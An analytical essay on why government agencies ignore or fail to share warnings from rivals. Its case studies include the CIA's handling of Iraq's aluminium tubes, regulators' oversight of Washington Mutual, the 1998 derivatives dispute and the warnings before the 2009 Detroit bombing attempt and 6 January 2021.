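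The Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories and had the government's leading centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts wrote that the tubes were barely wide enough for a practical centrifuge and were more likely meant for something else, such as rockets. They admitted they knew of no Iraqi rocket that matched, but by 9 May they had found one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had earlier seen tubes of the same diameter and thickness at a Baghdad factory that made 81 mm rockets. Iraq had 160,000 such tubes in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996.

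The match should have counted heavily against the centrifuge theory. If a buyer of centrifuge parts had one chance in 20 of ordering tubes with exactly the dimensions of an existing rocket, an analyst who was 90 per cent sure that the tubes were for centrifuges should have become only 31 per cent sure. CIA analysts explained the match by arguing that the rockets were a cover story. If a centrifuge buyer would disguise an order this way half the time, the analyst's confidence should have fallen only to 82 per cent.

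The CIA therefore needed evidence that Iraq was likely to be disguising the tubes' purpose, and it had little beyond Iraq's record of deception. Iraq had declared its rocket tubes to inspectors in 1996, long before the disputed order. It would also have had to machine the new tubes heavily to make rotors, which would have wasted the precise finish it had requested. The WMD Commission wrote that in some quarters the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because analysts took evidence both for and against it as support.

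### What checking would have shown

Most of the CIA's other arguments also rested on facts that its analysts could have looked up or asked about.

| Argument for centrifuges | What a check found |
|---|---|
| The alloy was too costly for rockets | American military engineers said it was a standard, low-cost choice, and American, Russian and Swiss rockets used it |
| The walls were too thick for rockets | Iraq's own rocket tubes had walls of the same thickness |
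| Iraq agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, a high price that suggested a national priority | An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes, without the tight tolerances |
| The dimensions resembled those of a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s | Zippe told Energy analysts that his rotor walls were no more than 1 mm thick |
| Iraq wanted tolerances too tight for rockets | They were needlessly tight for rockets but looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges |

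Energy analysts added that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign weapon often ask for more precision than they need. Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa, whose tubes matched Iraq's in dimensions and alloy. According to the WMD Commission, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's main centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had tried twice to get the specifications from the foreign government. Either way, the CIA did not have them until well after the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003.

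The agencies did not see all of each other's work. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, none of which offered new support for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or answer them. The CIA told the Senate committee that it had written these papers for the president, in reply to particular questions, or on very narrow points.

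The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported the CIA and judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But its Iraq analyst had not read any of the Energy Department's papers. He had heard of that department's position from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which both strongly opposed it. He also did not know the size of Iraq's existing rocket tubes. CIA analysts still became more confident because the rocket experts agreed with them.

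In September 2002 the CIA gave its data to outside contractors. A day later, without consulting the Energy Department about the data, they reported that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets. The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes. A first report, in January 2003, described five tests and said that one tube had run at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours. After the Energy Department questioned it, a corrected version listed 31 tests and said that the tube had run for 65 minutes. No other tube reached that speed without apparent damage. Energy Department analysts pointed out that a centrifuge rotor has to run at full speed for years.

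Senate staff asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst why he had not brought in the Energy Department. He said that the CIA had paid for the tests and was trying "to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

### How the dissent was counted

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate on Iraq's weapons, described in an earlier section, reported that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The number of agencies was a misleading measure of the evidence. The majority included the NSA and the agency that interprets satellite images, neither of which had any special knowledge of rotors. The rocket experts did not attend the meeting that settled the text, where the DIA represented them.

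The dissenters were the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). Their votes were not independent either, since INR agreed with Energy's technical analysis. But INR went further and argued that the evidence as a whole did not show that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. According to OnTheIssues, a website that reprints some of the Senate committee's conclusions, the committee sided with INR on this point. The estimate printed both dissents at length, but the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that officials played them down when they made the public case for war.

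Beck (2005), in *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics*, argues that INR was the most accurate of the intelligence agencies on both Vietnam and Iraq and also the most ignored. It had at most about 350 staff, but its reports were highly regarded and its analysts stayed in their posts for a long time. Two cases in which INR was right can't establish how reliable it was. Readers in 2002 would have needed to know how often its other dissents had proved wrong.

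Inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes, many more tubes that had corroded outdoors, and documents showing why Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications. The IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. After the invasion, American investigators also concluded that rockets were the best explanation. They noted some unresolved questions, such as why Iraq was willing to accept poorer tubes from its own factories while it was still seeking better ones abroad.

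The judgment that this was a failure does not rest on hindsight. Energy analysts published their main evidence in 2001, and the Senate staff tried to set aside postwar discoveries until they had finished reviewing the earlier intelligence.

### Rivalry or conviction

The CIA discounted a rival's evidence, but rivalry was not necessarily the reason. Its analysts used evidence from other organizations that agreed with them. They readily accepted support from the DIA and the Army, which were also separate agencies with reputations to protect, and they relied on a single report from a foreign intelligence service for the claim that Saddam Hussein was personally interested in the tubes.

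The CIA was also inconsistent about which experts it trusted. It could reasonably prefer the Army's specialists to the Energy Department on rockets, since the department's field was nuclear technology. By the same standard it should have deferred to the department on centrifuges, but it trusted its own analyst instead. The WMD Commission blamed analysts' attachment to the assumption that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and found no evidence of political pressure on their judgments. The assumption went back to 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than American intelligence had believed. Analysts did not want to repeat that mistake.

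Rivalry probably made it harder for the CIA's analysts to change their minds. The analyst's remark about the spin tests suggests that he saw them as the CIA's property. The decision to give the data to contractors also resembles a habit that Chicago Booth draws from the rivalry studies, that of organisations paying outsiders for knowledge their own colleagues already have. But the CIA did not simply refuse to learn from its rivals, since it asked the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory to examine the tubes. Oak Ridge found that the tubes could enrich uranium, though poorly, and the CIA used only the finding that they could. It seems to have kept the parts of its rivals' work that fitted what it already believed.

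George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the Senate committee that he had been unaware of the dispute over the tubes until mid-September 2002, some 17 months after the Energy Department first disagreed. By then the CIA was about to supply most of the estimate's text on them.

Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot" in the affair, which is fair on the tubes. But the department also wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and on reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position "made sense politically but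 not substantively". An official who trusted the department on both the tubes and the wider programme, or on neither, would have been wrong about one of them.

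## Why accepting a warning can cost an agency its authority

An official may ignore a rival agency's warning, even after checking it and believing it, because she fears her agency will lose jurisdiction. If her agency acts on the warning, politicians may ask why the rival saw the danger first and whether the rival should have the job instead.

### Autonomy before growth

In the chapter "Turf" of *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson argued that agency executives care more about autonomy than growth. By autonomy he meant having a task that clearly belongs to them, with few rivals and few constraints from above. They like larger budgets, but they will turn down money and staff that come with a task likely to bring them competitors or critics. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century, kept it out of drug enforcement because he feared the work would corrupt his agents. After the Second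 World War the US Army supported a separate air force, although this meant giving up a large part of its own strength.

Wilson offered executives some rules of thumb for protecting their agency's autonomy. They should look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight any organisation that tries to take over theirs. They should refuse work that is far from the agency's main mission or likely to divide its supporters, be wary of joint ventures, and avoid anything that has caused the agency serious trouble before.

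The rules about rivals and joint ventures also apply to warnings. A rival that warns about a danger in another agency's field may be taking the first step towards claiming that field. Its warning often comes with a proposal to work together, such as a joint inspection, which would put the rival's staff inside the agency's operation. An executive may have good reasons to resist, since an agency with sole charge of a task can act quickly and the public knows whom to hold responsible if the task goes wrong.

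### What an agency concedes by acting

An agency that acts on a rival's warning concedes that the rival can spot dangers in its field, and that its own staff were watching and missed this one. A legislator who wants to move a task to another agency can cite either point. The fear of losing a task differs from the fear of blame, because an agency can lose the task even if the warning prevents the harm and nobody is at fault.

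Suppose that acting on a rival's warning would prevent the harm but carry a 5 per cent chance that the legislature gives the task to the rival. If the agency ignores the warning and the harm occurs, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing the task. Officials who cared only about keeping the task would act if they thought the harm more than 10 per cent likely (5 divided by 50). If they cared equally about preventing the harm, they would act above about 3 per cent. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of the response, but they show how officials who care about public safety can still require too high a probability of harm before they act.

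An agency that acts on a danger its own staff found does not strengthen a rival's claim to jurisdiction. So if officials ignore a rival's warning because they fear losing jurisdiction, we would expect them to act on the same evidence from their own staff. An investigator can sometimes check whether they did.

Officials can also avoid choosing between heeding a warning and keeping their authority. They can take the precaution and present it as their own idea, which protects the public just as well. Or they can deny the rival access to the evidence, so that any warning it gives is poorly supported and the agency can reasonably give it little weight.

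### A model of keeping and sharing

Wilson had earlier described how the Drug Enforcement Administration gave more money for undercover drug buys to regions with more significant arrests. A heroin network might run from Mexico through Detroit to New York, so several regions had an interest in the same case, and each had a reason to keep its informants to itself.

Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016) cite this case in *Turf Wars* and model the problem as a game. One player, the holder, has jurisdiction over a project. She can keep it, refer it to a partner or share it. Each player with jurisdiction then decides whether to work on the project, at a fixed cost. Each player's ability is a number from 0 to 1 that both players know, and a player who works adds her ability to the project's output.

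Output brings two rewards. Each player receives the same payment for every unit, whoever produced it. The other reward is a prize that grows with output and represents credit, such as a promotion or public recognition. A holder who keeps the project wins the whole prize. If she shares it, output may rise, but her partner may win the prize, and the abler player is more likely to win it.

The researchers tested the model at Columbia University with 192 people, who played 60 rounds with changing partners. To simplify the game, they split the prize in proportion to each player's chance of winning it. The partner's ability was always 0.95, and working cost 220 points. Each unit of output was worth 380 points to the pair, but the researchers varied how much of this went into the prize. The table applies the model to a holder with an ability of 0.75.

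| Prize as a share of the reward | Holder's points if she keeps the project | Holder's points if she shares it | Pair's points if she keeps it | Pair's points if she shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 37 | 51 | 65 | 206 |
| 95 per cent | 58 | 42 | 65 | 206 |

Sharing more than triples the pair's total in both rows. But the holder receives only 40 per cent of the prize when she shares, because her partner is abler. When the prize is 80 per cent of the reward, the payment for joint output makes up for this loss. At 95 per cent, the payment is too small to do so, and she keeps the project.

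Players behaved much as the model predicts. Holders with an ability of 0.75 kept the project at most 8 per cent of the time when the prize was 80 per cent of the reward or less, and 84 per cent of the time when it was 95 per cent. Those with an ability of 0.55 or 0.95 almost never kept it, whatever the prize. The weaker holders could not have profited from working alone, and the stronger ones could expect half of a much larger prize. The model therefore predicts the most trouble from an agency that can do a task adequately but has a rival that can do it better.

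Removing the prize would not solve the problem. When it was only 15 per cent of the reward, working was not worthwhile for any player, and players often did nothing. The best prize in the model is large enough to make players work but too small to make them keep the project to themselves.

Herrera and colleagues point out that their players cannot bargain over how to divide the gains, and that nobody supervises them or chooses who takes part. A legislature can do all three. Herrera and colleagues also assume that no outsider can force the holder of information to share it, which is only partly true of governments.

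The game also leaves out the problem of deciding whether a rival's warning is true, because the players know what the project is worth. The experiment reassigned roles each round, so no player could lose jurisdiction permanently. Real agencies can, which probably makes them more protective than the players were. On the other hand, agencies can return favours, which the players could not do because their partners changed.

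### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank with $307 billion in assets, failed on 25 September 2008. Its collapse remains the largest bank failure in American history. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision, the part of the Treasury responsible for savings banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also monitored the bank. It insured the deposits and would have to pay depositors if the bank could not.

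The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), found that the bank failed mainly because its managers pursued risky mortgage lending with lax standards and weak controls. In mid-2005, FDIC staff wrote that risky loans and poor checks on borrowers could put the bank under stress in a bad economy. They graded the bank on a scale from A (safest) to E, and the Office of Thrift Supervision rated it separately from 1 (best) to 5.

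| Year | FDIC's grade | Office's rating | Result of the FDIC's request to send in more examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | B/C | 2 | Granted, except for an affiliate that made subprime loans |
| 2006 | B/C | 2 | Refused in September, partly granted in November |
| 2007 | B/C, then C | 2 | Granted, without access to home-loan files |
| 2008 | D, then E | 3 from February, 4 from 18 September | Granted, with a complaint about the number of examiners |

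Under a 2002 agreement between the banking regulators, the FDIC had to ask for access and show that the bank was in poor condition or getting worse. A rating of 3 or worse would have been enough, but the Office set the rating and also decided whether other signs of decline were serious enough. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called the arrangement circular, since the FDIC needed access to show the risk that would entitle it to access.

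Before 2005 the FDIC had regulated a smaller bank owned by the same parent company, and the Office had routinely used FDIC examiners. After that bank merged into Washington Mutual, the FDIC was only the insurer. When it asked to join reviews of risky lending in 2006, the Office's regional director refused, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with any of the Office's findings. The FDIC replied that it did not have to disagree with the findings in order to examine the bank. In November the Office allowed one FDIC examiner to work at the bank while its own team was there, but said it did not want FDIC staff to take an active part.

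In 2007 the FDIC wanted to read the loan files because it doubted that the Office's examiners had studied them closely enough. The Office refused, saying that reading files was the regulator's job, not the insurer's.

The Office's rating also largely determined what the bank paid for its insurance. From 2003 to 2006 the bank paid no premium because it had a rating of 2 and enough capital, whatever FDIC staff thought. The FDIC could have acted against the bank directly, but first it would have had to formally ask the Office to act and wait up to 60 days. If the Office did nothing, FDIC staff would have needed approval from the FDIC's board, on which the director of the Office had a seat. In an emergency they could have acted without asking the Office first, but they would still have needed the board's approval.

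In May 2008 the FDIC told the Office that it disagreed with the Office's plan to keep the bank's rating at 3. It thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital, and in August it argued in writing for a 4. On 8 September, when the FDIC's head of supervision asked for a meeting within days, the Office's chief operating officer replied that the regional staffs should finish their discussions first. Two days later the FDIC told the bank's new chief executive that it intended to rate the bank 4. The Office agreed to a 4 on 18 September, a week before the bank failed.

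The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund. It had estimated that closing the bank and paying out its depositors would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

### Turf or deference

Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate's investigation, accused the Office of a petty turf war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The restrictions on access fit that description, since the Office would share its conclusions but did not want another agency to examine the evidence. The inspectors general thought the Office took the FDIC's requests as an insult to its examiners' abilities.

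But the Office also failed to act on warnings from its own staff. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime affiliate between 2004 and 2008, yet its officials did not discuss enforcement action until 2008. If fear of the FDIC had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have acted on their own examiners' findings, because doing so would have made the Office look vigilant.

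The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed a culture of deference to the bank's managers. In a 2007 e-mail the Office's director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent". In July 2008 he e-mailed its chief executive to announce a mild enforcement measure, and apologised twice for telling him by e-mail. The Office did not sign the measure until September.

The examination fees that Washington Mutual paid also made up a significant part of the Office's budget, according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. American banks could sometimes change regulators by changing their charters, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the Office in 2007. The Office could therefore have lost authority over Washington Mutual by being too strict with it, as well as by yielding to the FDIC. The Office may have deferred to the bank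 partly to protect its jurisdiction, though no document the investigators published proves this motive.

The FDIC accepted the rating of 2 from 2005 through 2007, because borrowers were still repaying and the bank was profitable. The agencies' disagreement in 2008 was partly honest, because they had different aims. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, observed that a regulator wants to nurse a bank back to health, while an insurer wants to deal with a weak bank before it loses its value.

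Fear for jurisdiction best explains the limits on the FDIC's access, and deference better explains why the Office did so little with what it knew. How much the limits mattered is unclear. The FDIC did make some visits, but what it learned from them did not lead it to challenge the rating before 2008. If its examiners had read the loan files in 2007, they might have objected a year earlier, but by then the bank had already made many of its worst loans. Reich told the Senate that the bank failed because of a $16.4 billion run on deposits after other financial firms had failed. The inspectors general agreed that the run determined when the bank failed, but thought that losses on its loans would eventually have exhausted its capital anyway.

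In 2010 Congress abolished the Office and divided its work among other regulators, including the FDIC.

### The derivatives dispute of 1998

The agencies that opposed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1998 gave a legal reason, which deserves more weight than the Office's reason for withholding loan files. The CFTC regulates futures, which are standard, exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. By the 1990s banks and companies were also making trillions of dollars' worth of private contracts, known as over-the-counter derivatives. In a common type, the swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a share price.

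Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, suspected that the government was not watching the derivatives market closely enough. In April 1998 she raised this concern with the president's working group on financial markets. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes handwritten notes of the meeting. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, said that the financial industry was "petrified" and that if Born asked for public comments on new rules, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London.

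Born went ahead on 7 May with *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a paper that invited comments on whether the rules should change. On the same day Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said they had "grave concerns" in a joint statement published by the Treasury Department (1998). They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and feared that its action would make the legal status of some contracts less certain.

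Rubin's deputy explained the legal problem that summer in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The CFTC could regulate most swaps only if they counted as futures. The law required futures to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them, and it had no power to exempt futures on certain securities, including many company shares. If swaps on those shares counted as futures, they would be illegal. A court might refuse to enforce them, so a party that had lost money on one could try to avoid paying. The SEC also held that ordinary swaps were not futures.

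The danger was real in principle, regardless of who gained from the argument, but the evidence that it was already disrupting business was weaker. Summers mentioned reports that dealers had pulled back from selling contracts to farm businesses and that a software company was moving some of its work to Britain.

On 5 June the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC asked Congress for more than the stated problem required. A law declaring existing contracts enforceable would have dealt with the risk to those contracts. The three agencies asked for limited protection of that kind, but also for a temporary ban on new CFTC rules for any swap. Summers defended the ban by arguing that the prospect of regulation was itself unsettling the market. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser who worked for none of the agencies in the dispute, took Born's concern more seriously than those three did. She objected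 that by Summers's reasoning the government could never discuss regulating any market, and she worried that a pension fund might lose heavily on derivatives while officials studied the question.

According to the notes, Rubin also said he did not "disagree w/ substance" of what the CFTC was doing but thought there was a better way to proceed. If the notes are accurate, he objected less to Born's concern than to the CFTC acting on it alone. But nobody knows who took the notes or how closely they follow what people said.

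Born's warning was a claim to jurisdiction. If the CFTC had been right about the law, its authority would have grown greatly, so the other agencies had some reason to suspect its motives. The warning was also general, and Born had not predicted the 2008 crisis.

Her opponents did not try to take the power for themselves, but they may still have been defending turf. In Wilson's account, executives fight to keep rivals out even when they do not want more work. Most of the large dealers already answered to banking or securities regulators, and CFTC rules would have given them another supervisor.

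In September 1998 evidence of the danger came from the market instead of a rival agency. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to trade derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. In October Congress nonetheless barred the CFTC from acting for six months, although Born had already promised to propose no new rules until the next Congress met. The working group recommended in November 1999 that most financial derivatives should stay outside the CFTC's authority. Born's successor signed the recommendation, and a law put it into effect in 2000. By mid-2008 the face value of these contracts worldwide had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue after using them to sell protection on mortgage investments.

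If jurisdiction had been the main objection, the agencies' opposition should have weakened once the CFTC had given way and the hedge fund had shown the danger. They kept their position, which suggests they believed in it or did not want to fight the financial industry. Rubin later said he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's resistance was insurmountable. Years later, Born attributed her colleagues' resistance to faith in free markets and a wish to keep the big banks happy.

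## Telling the mechanisms apart, and what reforms have achieved

A narrow mission, fear of blame, secrecy, disbelief and fear for jurisdiction can all produce the same record, in which one agency knew of a danger and the agency that could have acted did nothing. An investigator can sometimes tell these mechanisms apart by asking what would have led the agencies to share the warning or act on it. Each mechanism creates a different obstacle, so removing an obstacle should help only if it was blocking the warning.

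| If the cause is | This change should cure it | What an earlier case showed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Sharing the file | The NSA cleared its reports on a future September 11 hijacker within a day of the FBI's request, but FBI headquarters still kept criminal agents out of the search |
| Judgments of credibility | Proof the receiver can check | The Energy Department had such proof about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and the CIA did not change its mind |
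| Fear for jurisdiction | The same warning from a body with no claim on the task | The Office of Thrift Supervision also failed to act on its own examiners' findings about Washington Mutual |
| Blame | A written record that the agency received the warning | Untested with mad cow disease, because Britain's agriculture ministry took about 16 months to consult the health department |
| Mission | A named owner for the danger | The FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6 per cent of its staff worked on it |

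When a reform works, that is good evidence for the mechanism it addresses. Failure is weaker evidence against the mechanism, because a warning may face two obstacles at once. For example, a report may be secret and also concern a danger that nobody at the receiving agency is responsible for. Declassifying it without assigning responsibility would change nothing, and neither would assigning responsibility to someone who can't read it. An investigator who looked at each reform separately would wrongly conclude that neither secrecy nor the agency's mission mattered.

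The reforms also overlap. Sharing a file often reveals its source, which makes the report easier to believe, and naming an owner for each warning makes it clear whom to blame.

Proof will also persuade an official who had good reason to doubt a warning. An investigator therefore needs the comparison with evidence from the official's own staff, described in the previous section, to show that the official discounted a warning because of who sent it.

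### A bomb over Detroit

By the end of 2004 Congress had loosened the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigation and set up the National Counterterrorism Center. If secrecy had been the main obstacle before the September 11 attacks, warnings should have passed between agencies much more easily after these changes.

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb caught fire without exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the attack.

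American agencies had collected most of the relevant intelligence since mid-October. On 18 November Abdulmutallab's father told American embassy officers in Abuja, Nigeria, that extremists might be influencing his son, who planned to travel to Yemen. Other reports covered the Yemeni branch's plans and a man officials later believed was Abdulmutallab.

After a quick review, the White House (2010) concluded that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could see all these fragments but had not connected them. It did not think that poor sharing had contributed. The former chairs of the 9/11 Commission told senators much the same that month, according to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010).

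The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, several of which concern sharing. The CIA did not send out one key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the bureau's own systems because of a wrong setting in her computer profile. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had said that this case was unlike 2001 because the agencies had shared what they knew. Two members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected that claim.

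But Chambliss and Burr also wrote that the CIA and the center each had access to all the relevant reporting. Neither raised the alarm, which, by the test in the table, counts against secrecy as the main cause, although secrecy played a part.

The White House described the overlap between the CIA and the center as deliberate redundancy, the kind of insurance that Landau had recommended. It failed because analysts at both, like those at the NSA, were concentrating on attacks that the group might carry out inside Yemen, so all three agencies were likely to miss the same plot.

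The law made the center the government's primary organisation for analysing terrorism intelligence. Yet the center told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "no one entity within the [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting such reports. Its daily threat reports covered only the gravest threats, and no single office there examined the rest. The law had not made any particular person responsible. Correcting for a narrow mission probably requires an official who knows that dealing with the danger is her job and has time to do it.

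Decisions about Abdulmutallab himself also passed through several offices. Embassy officials recommended that he go on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the center judged that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database, and they did not believe the rules let them give extra weight to the father's report. The State Department could have revoked his visa, but it missed that he had one because his name was misspelled, and it relied on the intelligence agencies to say who was dangerous. According to the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), people at each stage assumed that someone at another stage had done the thorough checking.

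Rivalry is harder to assess. Officers from the agencies consistently told the panel that turf had played no direct part, but its members, who included a former deputy director of the CIA, were sceptical. They thought the center and the CIA's Counterterrorism Center were wasting effort on disputes, many of them about articles for the president's daily intelligence briefing. The father's warning is the nearest thing to a test, because he had no interest in who ran American counterterrorism. His warning got no further than others had, so fear of losing jurisdiction can't have been the only obstacle.

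The agencies also had a reasonable defence. Officials told the Senate committee that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had looked more pressing. The panel, citing Wohlstetter, called this a problem of signals and noise, but still thought analysts could have found the connections. It was less sure that a nomination to the No Fly List would have succeeded under the rules at the time.

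### Threats before 6 January 2021

Classification explains even less about the warnings before 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Many of the threats were on public websites. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) published a report on what the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security did with them. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, as Roll Call's *Senate report dings FBI, DHS for not heeding warnings about Jan. 6* (2023) notes, so its conclusions are those of one party, but it quotes the agencies' e-mails at length.

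On 27 December 2020 the FBI created a label for tips about the coming event. Tips with that label eventually included several dozen that mentioned the date, Washington and either the Capitol or a specific threat of violence. On 28 December the District of Columbia's fusion centre, an office where federal and local police pool information, sent the FBI a post by someone planning an attack. On 29 December the centre forwarded a neo-Nazi channel's call for supporters to march into the Capitol. The same day, the FBI's Washington office wrote that it had found no specific threats.

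On 3 January 2021 the FBI's Washington field office compiled a summary that included a video urging people to storm the Capitol, a tip that members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, were "coming for violence", and plans for an armed camp nearby. It concluded that the FBI had "identified no credible or verified threat". Steven D'Antuono, who ran the office, sent the full text to the FBI's deputy director because, he wrote, "I don't want him getting a sanitized version of events."

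Staff dismissed the tips one at a time, which can mislead even if each dismissal is sound. Suppose the FBI had 36 tips and each had a 3 per cent chance of describing a real plan. If the tips were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be 67 per cent. If all 36 repeated the same rumour, the chance would still be 3 per cent. Staff can judge which figure is closer only by comparing the tips. Jennifer Moore, who headed intelligence at the Washington office, said her staff had done this, but the documents the FBI issued contained no overall assessment of the tips.

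The FBI issued only two reports specific to the events of 6 January 2021, both from distant field offices the evening before. One went by e-mail to a list that, according to Washington's police chief, nobody monitored around the clock. That report reached a Capitol Police officer but not the Capitol Police chief.

Homeland Security's intelligence office issued no warning specific to 6 January 2021. One of its staff had written to a colleague on 2 January that people seemed likely to try to hurt politicians. But critics had accused the office of collecting too much on Americans during the racial justice protests of 2020, and its analysts had become reluctant to report what they saw online. In at least one case, the office also assumed that the Capitol Police were getting the information elsewhere.

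Several of the mechanisms apply here:

- Blame fits Homeland Security best. Its analysts had recently seen colleagues criticised for reporting too much, and they wrongly thought the rules forbade them to pass on threats they did not find credible.
- Mission and credibility worked together at the FBI. Its staff applied a standard suited to investigators, who need a credible and specific threat before they can take intrusive steps against a suspect. FBI policy set a lower bar for telling a partner agency, and the head of intelligence at the Washington office confused the two.
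- A rule much like originator control had some effect. An FBI official noted that much of the 3 January summary came from partners who were sensitive about the FBI sharing it.
- Fear for jurisdiction has little support, because no agency seemed anxious to be in charge. Defense officials thought that the Justice Department had the lead, while Justice officials said that nobody did.

The evidence on written records is mixed. The fusion centre's e-mails proved that the FBI had received its warnings, but this did not change the FBI's assessment. The FBI mostly briefed its partners by telephone. Moore said that this was faster and that a bulletin summarising vague threats would have been useless. Christopher Rodriguez, who ran the District's homeland security agency, disagreed, because a written assessment lets the reader see what has changed since the last one and why.

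The strongest argument in the FBI's defence is that another agency's bulletin might have added little, because the Capitol Police had written in their own assessment on 3 January that "Congress itself is the target". The force's leaders had part of the warning from their own staff and still did not prepare adequately. FBI and Justice officials had also seen Trump's supporters fight counter-protesters in November and December and expected more such fights, so they were relieved to hear that few counter-protesters were coming.

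The Justice Department's inspector general reported a simpler failure in December 2024. Before the event, the FBI had not asked all its field offices what they knew, a step its deputy director described as basic. The FBI also told Congress, inaccurately, that it had.

### Joint centres

Reformers have set up joint centres to overcome both secrecy and narrow missions. These centres seat people from several agencies in one office and give them access to one another's files. The evidence from 2009 suggests that the centres bring reports together more reliably than they get anyone to act on them.

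What the members bring also matters. Zegart gives another example from Bendor and Hammond, in which two honest bureaus each study two kinds of terrorist group.

| | Al-Qaeda groups planning attacks | Iran-linked groups planning attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau A | 10 of 50 (20 per cent) | 0 of 10 (0 per cent) |
| Bureau B | 10 of 10 (100 per cent) | 40 of 50 (80 per cent) |
| Both together | 20 of 60 (33 per cent) | 40 of 60 (67 per cent) |

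Each bureau reports that al-Qaeda groups are more likely to attack. A director who receives only these conclusions will agree, but the combined counts show that these groups are less likely to attack. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A joint centre that circulates finished judgments can therefore reach a wrong answer that it would have avoided by pooling the underlying records.

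The fusion centres received the harshest evaluation. By 2012 states and cities ran more than 70 of them with federal money and staff. That October the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, which examined the intelligence reports that Homeland Security's staff at the centres had drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department had cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process.

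The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. They called the work "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely". The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates for 2003 to 2011 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

Homeland Security called the findings out of date, inaccurate and misleading. The National Fusion Center Association said the subcommittee had misunderstood how the centres work. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the parent committee, also disagreed with the subcommittee's main conclusion and said the centres had contributed to terrorism cases and given the FBI many leads.

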